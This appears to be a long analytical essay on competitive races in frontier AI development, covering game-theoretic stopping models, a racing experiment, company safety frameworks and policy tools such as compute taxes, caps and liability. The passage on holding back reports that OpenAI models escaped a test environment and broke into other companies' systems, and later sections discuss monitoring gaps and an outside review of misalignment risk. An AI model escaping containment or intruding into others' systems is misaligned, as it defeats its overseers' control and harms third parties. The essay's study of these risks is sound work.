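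The lack of a finish line is a weaker objection. Bitcoin mining has no finish line either, and a miner's lead lasts about ten minutes, but miners still spend close to the full value of the prize because there is always another block to win. AI developers have a similar reason to keep spending if each new model wins them customers for a few months.

Arbel and Tokson consider one main exception, AI that improves itself. The developer that built it first might widen its lead over rivals because each improvement would speed up the next. They doubt this would last, since returns to research usually diminish and progress would eventually depend on hardware and electricity, where others could catch up. They also note that a few technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have given their owners a lead for decades.

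This exception matters a great deal for Gan's model because its takeoff period begins when AI can automate the engineering needed to build better AI. Evidence that chatbots are easy to copy is therefore a poor guide to how long a lead would last at that stage.

What developers believe about the prize also matters more than its actual size. A company that wrongly expects a lasting lead will race as hard as one that is right. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one, because each side takes the other's spending as proof that the competition is real.

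## When each AI developer would stop only if its rivals stopped

At Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if everyone else paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wanted a slower pace, but said that any deal "where they slow down and we slow down" would be very hard to enforce. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and take them as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did.

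On a separate panel, Hassabis was answering a question about every company and every country, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei's "they" refers to geopolitical adversaries rather than Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work out the competition between themselves. Accounts differ on who said that a slower pace "would be better for the world". The transcript, made with speech recognition software, attributes the words to Hassabis, while Transformer and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute them to Amodei.

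### Dilemma or coordination problem?

In a coordination problem, a firm would stop if its rival stopped and continue if its rival continued, so both may race although neither wants to. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm would continue even if its rival had stopped.

The same two firms can face either problem, depending on the hazard. Suppose that developing its technology raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 25% a year. Both firms discount the future at 10% a year, and a disaster would end their profits for good. A profit that starts at 1 a year is then worth

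1 / (discount rate + hazard − growth rate of profit)

If both firms stop, the hazard disappears, profits stay level, and each firm is worth 1/0.1, or 10. The table shows what a firm is worth when each firm either stops now or never stops.

| The firm | Its rival | Hazard of 0.45 a year | Hazard of 1 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continues | Continues | 3.3 | 1.18 |
| Continues | Stops | 20 | 1.67 |
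| Stops | Continues | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Stops | Stops | 10 | 10 |

If its rival stops, a firm gains by continuing alone only when the hazard is below 0.5, the rate at which its own development raises its profit. At a hazard of 0.45, it can double its value by continuing. At a hazard of 1, it would lose most of its value, so it stops too. These hazards are much too high to be forecasts, but the examples illustrate how greater danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

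Hassabis's answer fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination problem, because in both the firms prefer stopping together to racing together. Transformer called the executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma, while Fudenberg and Koh argue that it becomes a coordination problem once the risk is high enough. To tell which it is, someone would have to ask what Google would do if all its rivals had already stopped for good.

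### How far two firms go

The firms in the table choose once, without seeing each other's choice. In the main model of *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same fixed speed until they decide to stop. Stopping is permanent, and each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm and comes from developing the technology, not using it, so both firms keep earning without further risk once they have both stopped.

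Take a firm worth 100 whose rival has just stopped. Another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster. It gains about 3 and loses about 2, so it continues. If the chance of disaster were 4%, it would stop. In general, the firm continues as long as

proportional gain in profit from advancing > hazard

The discount rate doesn't matter here because both the gain and the loss apply to everything the firm expects to earn.

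This rule sets an upper bound on how far the technology goes. At some point, neither of two evenly matched firms would continue if the other stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. Before that point, each would continue even if the other stopped. The upper bound is therefore where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop.

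The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from advancing. The last firm still developing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm with no serious competitor.

In one of their examples, each year of development makes a firm's product 30% more valuable and wins it customers from its rival. When the firms are level, those customers are worth another 50%. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and rises with development:

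hazard after t years = 0.2 × e^(0.4t)

Two firms that are level with each other stop when the hazard reaches 0.8, which takes ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4, or about 3.5 years. The first row of the table shows when they would stop if they had to stop together and could choose the date.

| | Gain from advancing, and hazard, at the stopping point | Stopping point | Total chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
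| Common rule that suits both firms | 0.30 | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Lower bound | 0.43 | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Upper bound | 0.80 | 3.5 years | 78% |

The common rule stops them much earlier because it leaves out the business-stealing effect, the 50% that each firm gains by taking customers from the other. Without this effect, the three stopping points would be the same.

Firms that see everything and trust each other completely can therefore still go much too far. They are in a prisoner's dilemma for the first 3.5 years and face a coordination problem only after that. For example, they can't both plan to stop after two years, because each would gain by continuing alone once the other had stopped. The leading firm may still stop before the upper bound if the two firms stop at different times.

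### When news of a stop arrives late

A developer might not learn for months that a rival has stopped. Until it does, the rival falls behind, and both remain exposed to a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh model the delay as a random lag. In the earlier example with a hazard of 1, suppose one firm stops and the other stops as soon as it finds out. If that takes a year on average, the first firm is worth 4.7, against 1.18 if both race forever. With an average lag of 15 years, stopping first is worth no more than racing. If the lag is even longer, neither firm has a reason to stop while the other races, and they may continue until there is a disaster. Both could also stop, since each would stop if it expected the other to.

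A fifteen-year limit is long, so slow news alone is a weak obstacle in this example. The limit is shorter when the danger is smaller, and falls to six years at a hazard of 0.55, just above the dividing line.

When firms learn quickly that a rival has stopped, they no longer race endlessly, but a smaller problem remains. Each firm would rather stop second, since it can build a lead before it learns that the other has stopped. Both may therefore continue past the upper bound, though not for long, because the lead is small when news is fast.

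### When a firm doubts that its rival would stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop when stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being the rational type.

At a hazard of 1 and an average lag of three years, their formulas give three zones:

- With trust below about 7.5%, rational firms never stop, and disaster is certain.
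- With trust between 7.5% and 24%, two rational firms will stop together if each expects the other to, but they will race forever if each expects that. Neither will stop first on its own.
- With trust above 24%, stopping first beats an endless race, so two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The more they trust each other, the less likely it becomes.

In the example, firms need little trust because racing is almost suicidal. If the hazard were 0.55, the two thresholds would rise to about 57% and 58%. Trust therefore matters most when the hazard is just high enough to make firms willing to stop.

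Amodei's remarks fit this part of the model well. He seems to trust Hassabis, but not the adversaries, to slow down, and the hazard persists if even one rival never stops.

Faster detection has two opposite effects. The next table shows what a firm is worth under four strategies if it thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. In the first two columns, a rational rival stops on an agreed date. In the third, it stops when it learns that the firm has stopped.

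| Average lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival stopped | Stop first | Both race forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 1.48 | 1.45 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.48 | 1.63 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.48 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes three years to arrive, a firm does better to stop on the agreed date than to wait for it. If it takes only one year, waiting is the better choice, so both firms wait, neither stops, and the agreement fails. Stopping first would be worth only 1.06, so both keep racing.

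When the lag falls to three months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly, which is worth more to it than racing. Early stopping becomes possible again, with one firm leading and the other following, but it still isn't certain. With so little trust, there could be up to a 60% chance that two rational firms race forever. If each firm thought the other had an even chance of being rational, that limit would fall below 1%.

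A little more transparency can therefore do harm when trust is low. A regulator that tracks developers' progress would want detection to be fast enough for one firm to risk stopping first.

### When safety research can catch up

Few people in the AI industry ask for a permanent stop. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff of rival AI companies who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing did not ask any company to slow down immediately. In September, Amodei called for slowing development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Critics objected that government intervention might mainly protect the existing companies' profits.

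In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once that firm goes further, there is a risk, which rises or stays the same as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. Pausing doesn't remove the risk until safety knowledge catches up.

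"Racing" means always developing at top speed. Under "pacing", a firm that is behind catches up, the leader usually waits for it, and the two then advance together only as fast as safety knowledge does. The hazard determines which of these can be an equilibrium. In the table, a firm's own development again raises its profit at 50% a year, and its rival's development lowers that profit at 25% a year. The hazard is the same everywhere beyond the safety line.

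| Speed of safety progress | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of top speed | Hazard below 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.25 | Above 0.25 |
| 90% of top speed | Hazard below 0.025 | 0.025 to 0.05 | Above 0.05 |

Suppose the hazard is 0.2 when safety knowledge advances at half of top speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow by an extra 12.5% a year, which isn't worth the risk. But if the leader's rival is sure to race, the leader would give up 25% a year of growth relative to its rival by slowing down and avoid a hazard of only 0.2, so it races too. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone.

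In the table, faster safety progress makes racing much harder to sustain because the hazard jumps as soon as a firm crosses the line. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises gradually, faster progress has a weaker effect. It makes a racing firm pull ahead of safety knowledge more slowly, which reduces the firm's gain from racing but also slows the buildup of danger.

In an example with higher growth rates and safety knowledge advancing at half of top speed, racing remains an equilibrium unless each extra year's worth of development beyond the line adds at least 7.5 to the hazard. That threshold drops to 4.8 when safety knowledge advances at 90% of top speed, and it never falls below 4 at any speed. Better safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, but the firms may still have to agree to pace.

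Secrecy makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain. Suppose that rivals see a new system only when its developer releases it, six months after building it, and that safety knowledge advances at half the top speed of AI development. A firm can then race undetected for six months and gain a three-month lead over a rival that kept to the slower pace. If it thinks the lead is worth the risk, the agreement fails. When the hazard is intermediate, firms keep to the slower pace only if the delay is short enough. Unlike in the earlier model, shortening the delay always helps here, because neither firm suspects the other of being a type that never slows down.

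### More firms, unknown risks and harm to others

Both models have two firms, but several companies are developing frontier AI. The upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms if each sees the others stop and knows they are rational. Trusting all of one's rivals to stop is harder when there are more of them. If a developer has four rivals and each has an 80% chance of stopping, independently of the others, the chance that all four stop is about 41%.

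The models also assume that everyone knows the hazard and agrees on it, which is far from true of AI. In the example where both firms stop after 3.5 years, suppose one firm thinks the hazard is half its true level. If the other stopped at 3.5 years, this firm would continue alone until about 4.4 years, raising the total chance of disaster from 78% to 91%. For most of a year, it would look to its rival like a firm that never stops. A firm can therefore lose trust through an honest mistake, and better evidence about the danger would help firms agree on when to stop.

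Stopping may not end the danger either, for example if systems that already exist can still cause a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then looks at how fast the hazard is rising compared with how high it already is. It stops when

proportional gain in profit ≤ yearly rise in the hazard / (discount rate + hazard)

Suppose the hazard rises by 0.1 a year and the discount rate is 0.1. If the hazard is already 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.5, and a firm that gains 30% a year from advancing stops. If the hazard is already 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.2, and the same firm continues. The firm has less left to lose when the hazard is higher, so more danger prolongs the race.

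The most important assumption is probably that a disaster would end the firms' own profits, because that loss is the only reason they hold back. This assumption fits a disaster that destroys the whole industry much better than it fits a cyberattack or an engineered disease, where the developer might survive and pay for only part of the damage, like a mining company whose dam has failed. If a disaster cost each firm half its value instead of all of it, the upper bound in the same example would rise from 3.5 years to 5.2, and the total chance of disaster would rise to 97%.

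Even the common rule accounts only for the firms' own losses, as in Gan's model, so people outside the industry might not accept the 22% chance of disaster under it.

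## Evidence on competition and safety in AI development

Models of AI races depend on hazards and profits that nobody has measured. Evidence on how people and companies behave in such races comes mainly from one experiment and from what a few developers have said and done.

### An experiment with a simple race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and had them play companies racing to develop a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 of the participants.

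In each round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step forward and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in every round, whatever the opponent did. But at the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. Losers did not face this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had made half of their moves unsafely had a 30% chance of losing everything.

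The table shows a player's expected points if both players repeat the same move throughout the race.

| The player | Opponent | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

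When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who both play unsafe earn slightly more than two who both play safe, so unsafe play is better even for the pair. When the maximum risk is 60%, a player who had to make the same move every round would match the opponent's move, which makes the race a coordination problem.

But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves. Against an opponent who is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries only a 10% risk and raises the player's expected points from 59 to 99. Players in every group therefore still had some incentive to make an unsafe move.

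### What the participants did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their willingness to gamble in a separate task would affect how often they made unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. About 56% of moves were unsafe in both groups, and participants' choice of gamble didn't predict how they raced.

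Participants in the 10% group made 64% of their moves unsafely. This is significantly more than in the other groups in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and willingness to gamble. Besides facing different risks, the groups differed in nationality and timing. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and the researchers added the 10% group later, running it only after the others had finished.

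Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. In the clearest one, the odds of a player making an unsafe move were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. A player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of making an unsafe move would then have about a 70% chance.

This may overstate how much players reacted to each other, because some pairs may simply have been less careful from the start. With a separate baseline for each pair, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

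The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, the player who was behind was more likely to make an unsafe move next. But this result was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and the pattern seems to have reversed when that player's own last move had been unsafe.

Fear of losing is one possible explanation, but a player who cared only about the money would also take more risks when far behind. Losers can't suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose gains 1.4 points from each unsafe move at no risk.

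The risk in this experiment was also private, because unsafe play endangered only the player's own earnings, whereas the race models in the previous sections depend on a shared disaster. The participants were not AI developers, and they were playing for a few pounds.

The experiment's most important limitation is that every participant had a rival, so it can't show whether competition makes people less careful. The fishing studies are stronger on this point because they compared boats' behaviour with and without a race.

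### What companies promise if a rival is less careful

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards each capability requires. Some frameworks now describe what the company will do if a rival moves ahead with weaker safeguards.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI may do this only if it confirms the facts, announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

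The last condition prevents two companies with the same rule from repeatedly undercutting each other, because only the more careful one may relax its safeguards. But it lets the least careful developer set the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's block 60%. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they block only 61%. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision soon after OpenAI published it.

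OpenAI's reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's system, stricter safeguards at OpenAI may protect few people. But a company that might lose control of its own system adds a separate danger, however careless its rivals are. Suppose two companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing control. If one relaxes its safeguards and its chance rises to 3%, the total risk rises from about 2% to about 4%.

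Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. From 2023 it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

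In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The table compares the two companies' provisions.

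| Situation | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company has a clear lead | Delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant | Usual safeguards apply |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Matches or exceeds them, and delays if necessary | Usual safeguards apply |
| A rival moves ahead with weak safeguards | Makes no promise to delay, but would "strongly consider" a pause | May relax its safeguards under the conditions above |

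Anthropic's first two commitments apply to AI models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. They also require clear evidence about rivals, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. The second commitment resembles the coordination problem in the theoretical models, because Anthropic promises restraint if everyone else shows it.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. The policy does make this excuse harder to use quietly. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the danger from other developers, it has to publish its reasoning, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, have to approve.

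Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did.

Not every change went in the same direction. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to stop, because it thought its models at the time did not justify the stricter requirement. In April 2026 it made clear that it might pause in situations its commitments didn't cover, and it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. The number of revisions is therefore a poor measure of whether competition has weakened safety.

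### Testing time and safety staff

A company's safety framework matters less than what the company does before it releases a model. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up.

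Both accounts could be true. Automation may shorten a test from a month to a day without losing anything, but a company that stops testing after a day because the launch date has arrived may miss something that another week would have revealed. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which tests each company dropped and what the longer reviews used to find.

The evidence on staffing is also unclear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganisation can leave the same people doing the same work, so figures on staff and computing power would be more informative than the team's name.

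After expanding its monitoring in August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If half of a developer's compute went to activity of this kind, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. A developer could save the money spent on monitoring by skipping it, so it has an incentive to cut corners whether or not it has rivals.

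### When companies held back

Developers have sometimes delayed releasing their own models. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, giving up a possible lead. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

More recently, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also postponed its largest planned run of this training, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

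*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause is evidence that a company can sometimes slow down alone, though it was short and OpenAI had a serious security problem to fix.

OpenAI also kept working on its products and other research. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August its researchers were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. A company can therefore pause training on one set of models while its other research speeds up.

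The release of Astra, another OpenAI model, is harder to interpret. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra's hacking abilities might be "Critical", the highest level in its framework. A model at that level needs extra safeguards during development as well as before release, and the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Decided that Astra might be at the Critical level |
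| 18 August | Announced the pause, with many Astra workloads still on hold |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was at the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI had been working on safeguards for weeks before the release, though releasing two days after the formal announcement looks hasty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. The dates alone can't show whether OpenAI would have waited longer without competitors.

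OpenAI's written rules also fell behind its models. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Near the end of September, after the release, it was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wanted before major training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

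### An outside review and two resignations

Outsiders rarely see the evidence companies use to judge their own safety. One exception is *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions.

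METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

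METR's findings are good evidence that Anthropic, one of the more safety-minded companies, knows less about its models than it would need to if they were more capable. The findings don't show why. Anthropic might have gathered better evidence with more time, or the methods it needed may not exist yet.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk.

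By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

People who resign often know things that outsiders don't, and they give up a well-paid job, so their warnings deserve attention. But the most worried employees are also the most likely to leave, and two people's resignations can't show what most of their colleagues think. A "broken" culture could come from racing, bad management or both.

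### Did competition make the companies less careful?

There is good evidence that developers feel competitive pressure. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by developers and for government measures that "shift incentives", so that safety could keep pace with capabilities. However, companies have an interest in citing competitive pressure, because it makes a profitable decision look like one their rivals forced on them.

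Anthropic's new policy is the best evidence that competitive pressure changed what a company did, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason in writing. The policy changed a promise about the future but removed no existing safeguard. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, having to pause while less careful developers moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

Technical difficulty explains some of the same changes. Anthropic found that fixed lists of required safeguards were too rigid, and it has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for automated AI research because the threshold was hard to define. A company with no competitors would face the same problems, although it could take more time to solve them.

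Poor management plausibly explains some of OpenAI's failures. Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run in which models could use tools. The head of Hugging Face, one of the companies OpenAI's models broke into, told Fortune that watching agents' records closely was basic practice. OpenAI may have skipped some monitoring to save time or computing power, or misjudged where the danger was.

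Some of the conflict is honest disagreement about risk. Coxon, Hubinger and METR all took the danger from future AI seriously, but differed on how responsibly the companies were acting or how much their evidence proved. A manager who thinks current models are safe may approve a quick release without feeling pressure from rivals. Competition could still influence that judgement, since it is easier to believe a model is safe when a delay would be expensive.

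These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence can't show how much each one contributed. A better study would compare how long a company tests similar models just after a rival releases one and when no rival is close, but companies rarely publish enough about their testing to allow this. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting staff from METR and three other organisations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If these assessors could also record which tests the company shortened before a release, and why, they could provide some of the missing data.

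## Measures to limit AI scaling and how they change the incentive

A government that wants AI developers to build less or move more slowly can change the price of compute, how much compute the law allows, the reward for winning, how much of the harm a developer pays for, or what developers know about one another. Each of these measures has a rough precedent in other industries.

| What changes | Measure for AI | Precedent elsewhere |
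| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the input | Tax on compute | Charge per fishing boat |
| Permitted quantity | Cap on compute or on research | Catch quotas |
| Prize | Profit sharing among developers | Joint operation of an oil field |
| Developer's share of the harm | Liability, deposits, insurance | Clean-up bonds |
| Knowledge of rivals | Monitoring, publication of findings | Fishers who watch each other's spots |

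### Taxing compute

In the formula for a contest between n players over a prize V, a tax of t per unit raises the unit cost from c to c + t, so total input becomes

X = (n − 1)V / (n(c + t))

Three developers competing for a prize of 120 at a unit cost of 1 buy 80 units in total without a tax and 40 with a tax of 1 per unit. A fixed tax becomes less effective as chips get cheaper. If the unit cost falls to 0.5, the developers buy 53 units under the same tax. If the prize also doubles, they buy 107, more than they originally bought without the tax. Holding them to 40 would then take a tax of 3.5 per unit, seven times the unit cost.

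Developers also choose how to use their compute. Suppose a tax halved the compute of the three racing developers in Gan's model. If they kept the same split between customers and research, the equations imply that the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to 22 and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 66%. But the developers would do better to take compute away from customers until capability research had 95% of it, and the takeoff period would then be hardly longer than 18 months. The model exaggerates this problem, because its developers gain nothing from serving customers, while real ones need the revenue.

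A tax on capability research alone would avoid this, but tax inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use. Faivre and Cen point out that electricity is easy to tax because utilities already meter it, though a meter can't show which computations are for AI. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax would need to be large to limit compute. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of a computation, doubling the price of electricity reduces the quantity of compute in the contest formula by only 9%.

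Taxes have a political advantage in the United States because Congress can pass them with a simple majority, while most other laws need enough votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The revenue could also pay for inspectors and technical staff, whom regulators struggle to hire.

### Choosing between a tax and a cap

A government that knew exactly how much compute was worth to developers could reach the same quantity with a tax or a cap. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 how to choose when it doesn't know. A tax fixes the price and lets the quantity vary, while a cap fixes the quantity. If the harm from one more unit and its value to the industry both follow straight lines,

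loss under a tax / loss under a cap = (slope of marginal harm / slope of marginal value)²

A cap is safer when each extra unit of compute does much more harm than the last. A tax is better when every unit does about the same harm, because it lets the industry build more in years when compute is worth more.

Whether a cap is better than a tax at preventing a disaster with a threshold depends on how much regulators know about the threshold. Suppose that when the industry builds X units of compute, the last unit is worth 110 − X after costs in a boom and 90 − X in a slump. Booms and slumps are equally likely, and the government has to set its rule before it knows which will happen. Going past the threshold causes a disaster that costs 10,000. A tax of 50 per unit leads the industry to build 60 units in a boom and 40 in a slump, while a cap of 50 units leads it to build 50 in both. The table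 shows how much each rule loses on average compared with the best choice for each year.

| Where the threshold may be | Tax of 50 | Cap of 50 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere from 0 to 200 units | 0 | 50 |
| Anywhere from 50 to 60 units | 4,950 | 0 |

If the threshold could be anywhere up to 200 units, each unit adds a 1-in-200 chance of disaster, or an expected harm of 50, so a tax of 50 per unit equals that expected harm. But if the threshold is between 50 and 60, the same tax lets the industry build through that whole range in a boom.

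Nobody knows where the threshold for AI is, or whether there is a single one, so on this argument a tax might work well at first. The case for a cap grows stronger as tests narrow down where the danger begins. Demand for compute is also so hard to predict that a tax could miss its target by a long way, and regulators couldn't undo a disaster by raising the tax afterwards. They could instead set a low cap and raise it as each generation of systems proved safe.

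### More safety research without a speed limit

Regulators could require developers to use a larger share of their compute for safety without limiting the total. Gan finds that racing developers would offset part of the benefit by speeding up.

| Compute every developer spends on safety | Compute spent on capability research in the race | Chance of disaster in the race | Chance of disaster under a common rule on speed |
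| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When developers know more about safety, another month of delay removes less danger, so they have less reason to wait. With a safety share of 25%, they put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers. If they had kept that share at 50%, the chance of disaster would have fallen to about 46%, judging by the model's results for other rates of safety learning.

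The requirement still lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, but a fairly modest speed limit lowers it more, even with safety research at 5%. If a common rule could delay developers by no more than 12 months, the best rule would limit capability research to 7.7% of compute and lower the chance of disaster to 47%.

### When one developer slows down alone

A speed limit loses most of its effect if only one company follows it. Suppose one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the level that would suit all three under a common rule. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

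When one developer slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. They become more likely to win, and whether that makes them speed up depends on how large the prize is compared with what they would be worth without it. In Gan's model, a little restraint by one developer makes rivals speed up if the prize is small enough.

A promise by all three would not hold without enforcement either, because each would gain by speeding up again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes the same problem. The experts expected cost-effective measures by companies and governments to reduce all 24 risks they considered, but they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of them. Their estimates agree with those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

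### Making developers pay for the harm

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how large a developer's liability would have to be to stop a race between two developers. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if its system is safe, which has a probability of p. If the system is unsafe, both developers lose D, and a court also charges the one that deployed it L. That developer goes ahead once

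V ≥ (I + (1 − p)L) / p

The shared loss D drops out, as it did in the race to AGI, because it hits both developers whoever deploys.

Suppose I is 10, p is 80% and D is 100. Without liability, a developer deploys as soon as the prize reaches 12.5. For the two developers together, deployment is worthwhile only when the prize reaches 62.5, because there is a 20% chance that they lose 200 between them. Liability of 100 raises the developer's threshold to 37.5, and liability of 200, or 2D, raises it to 62.5. Liability would have to be higher still to cover harm to people outside the two companies.

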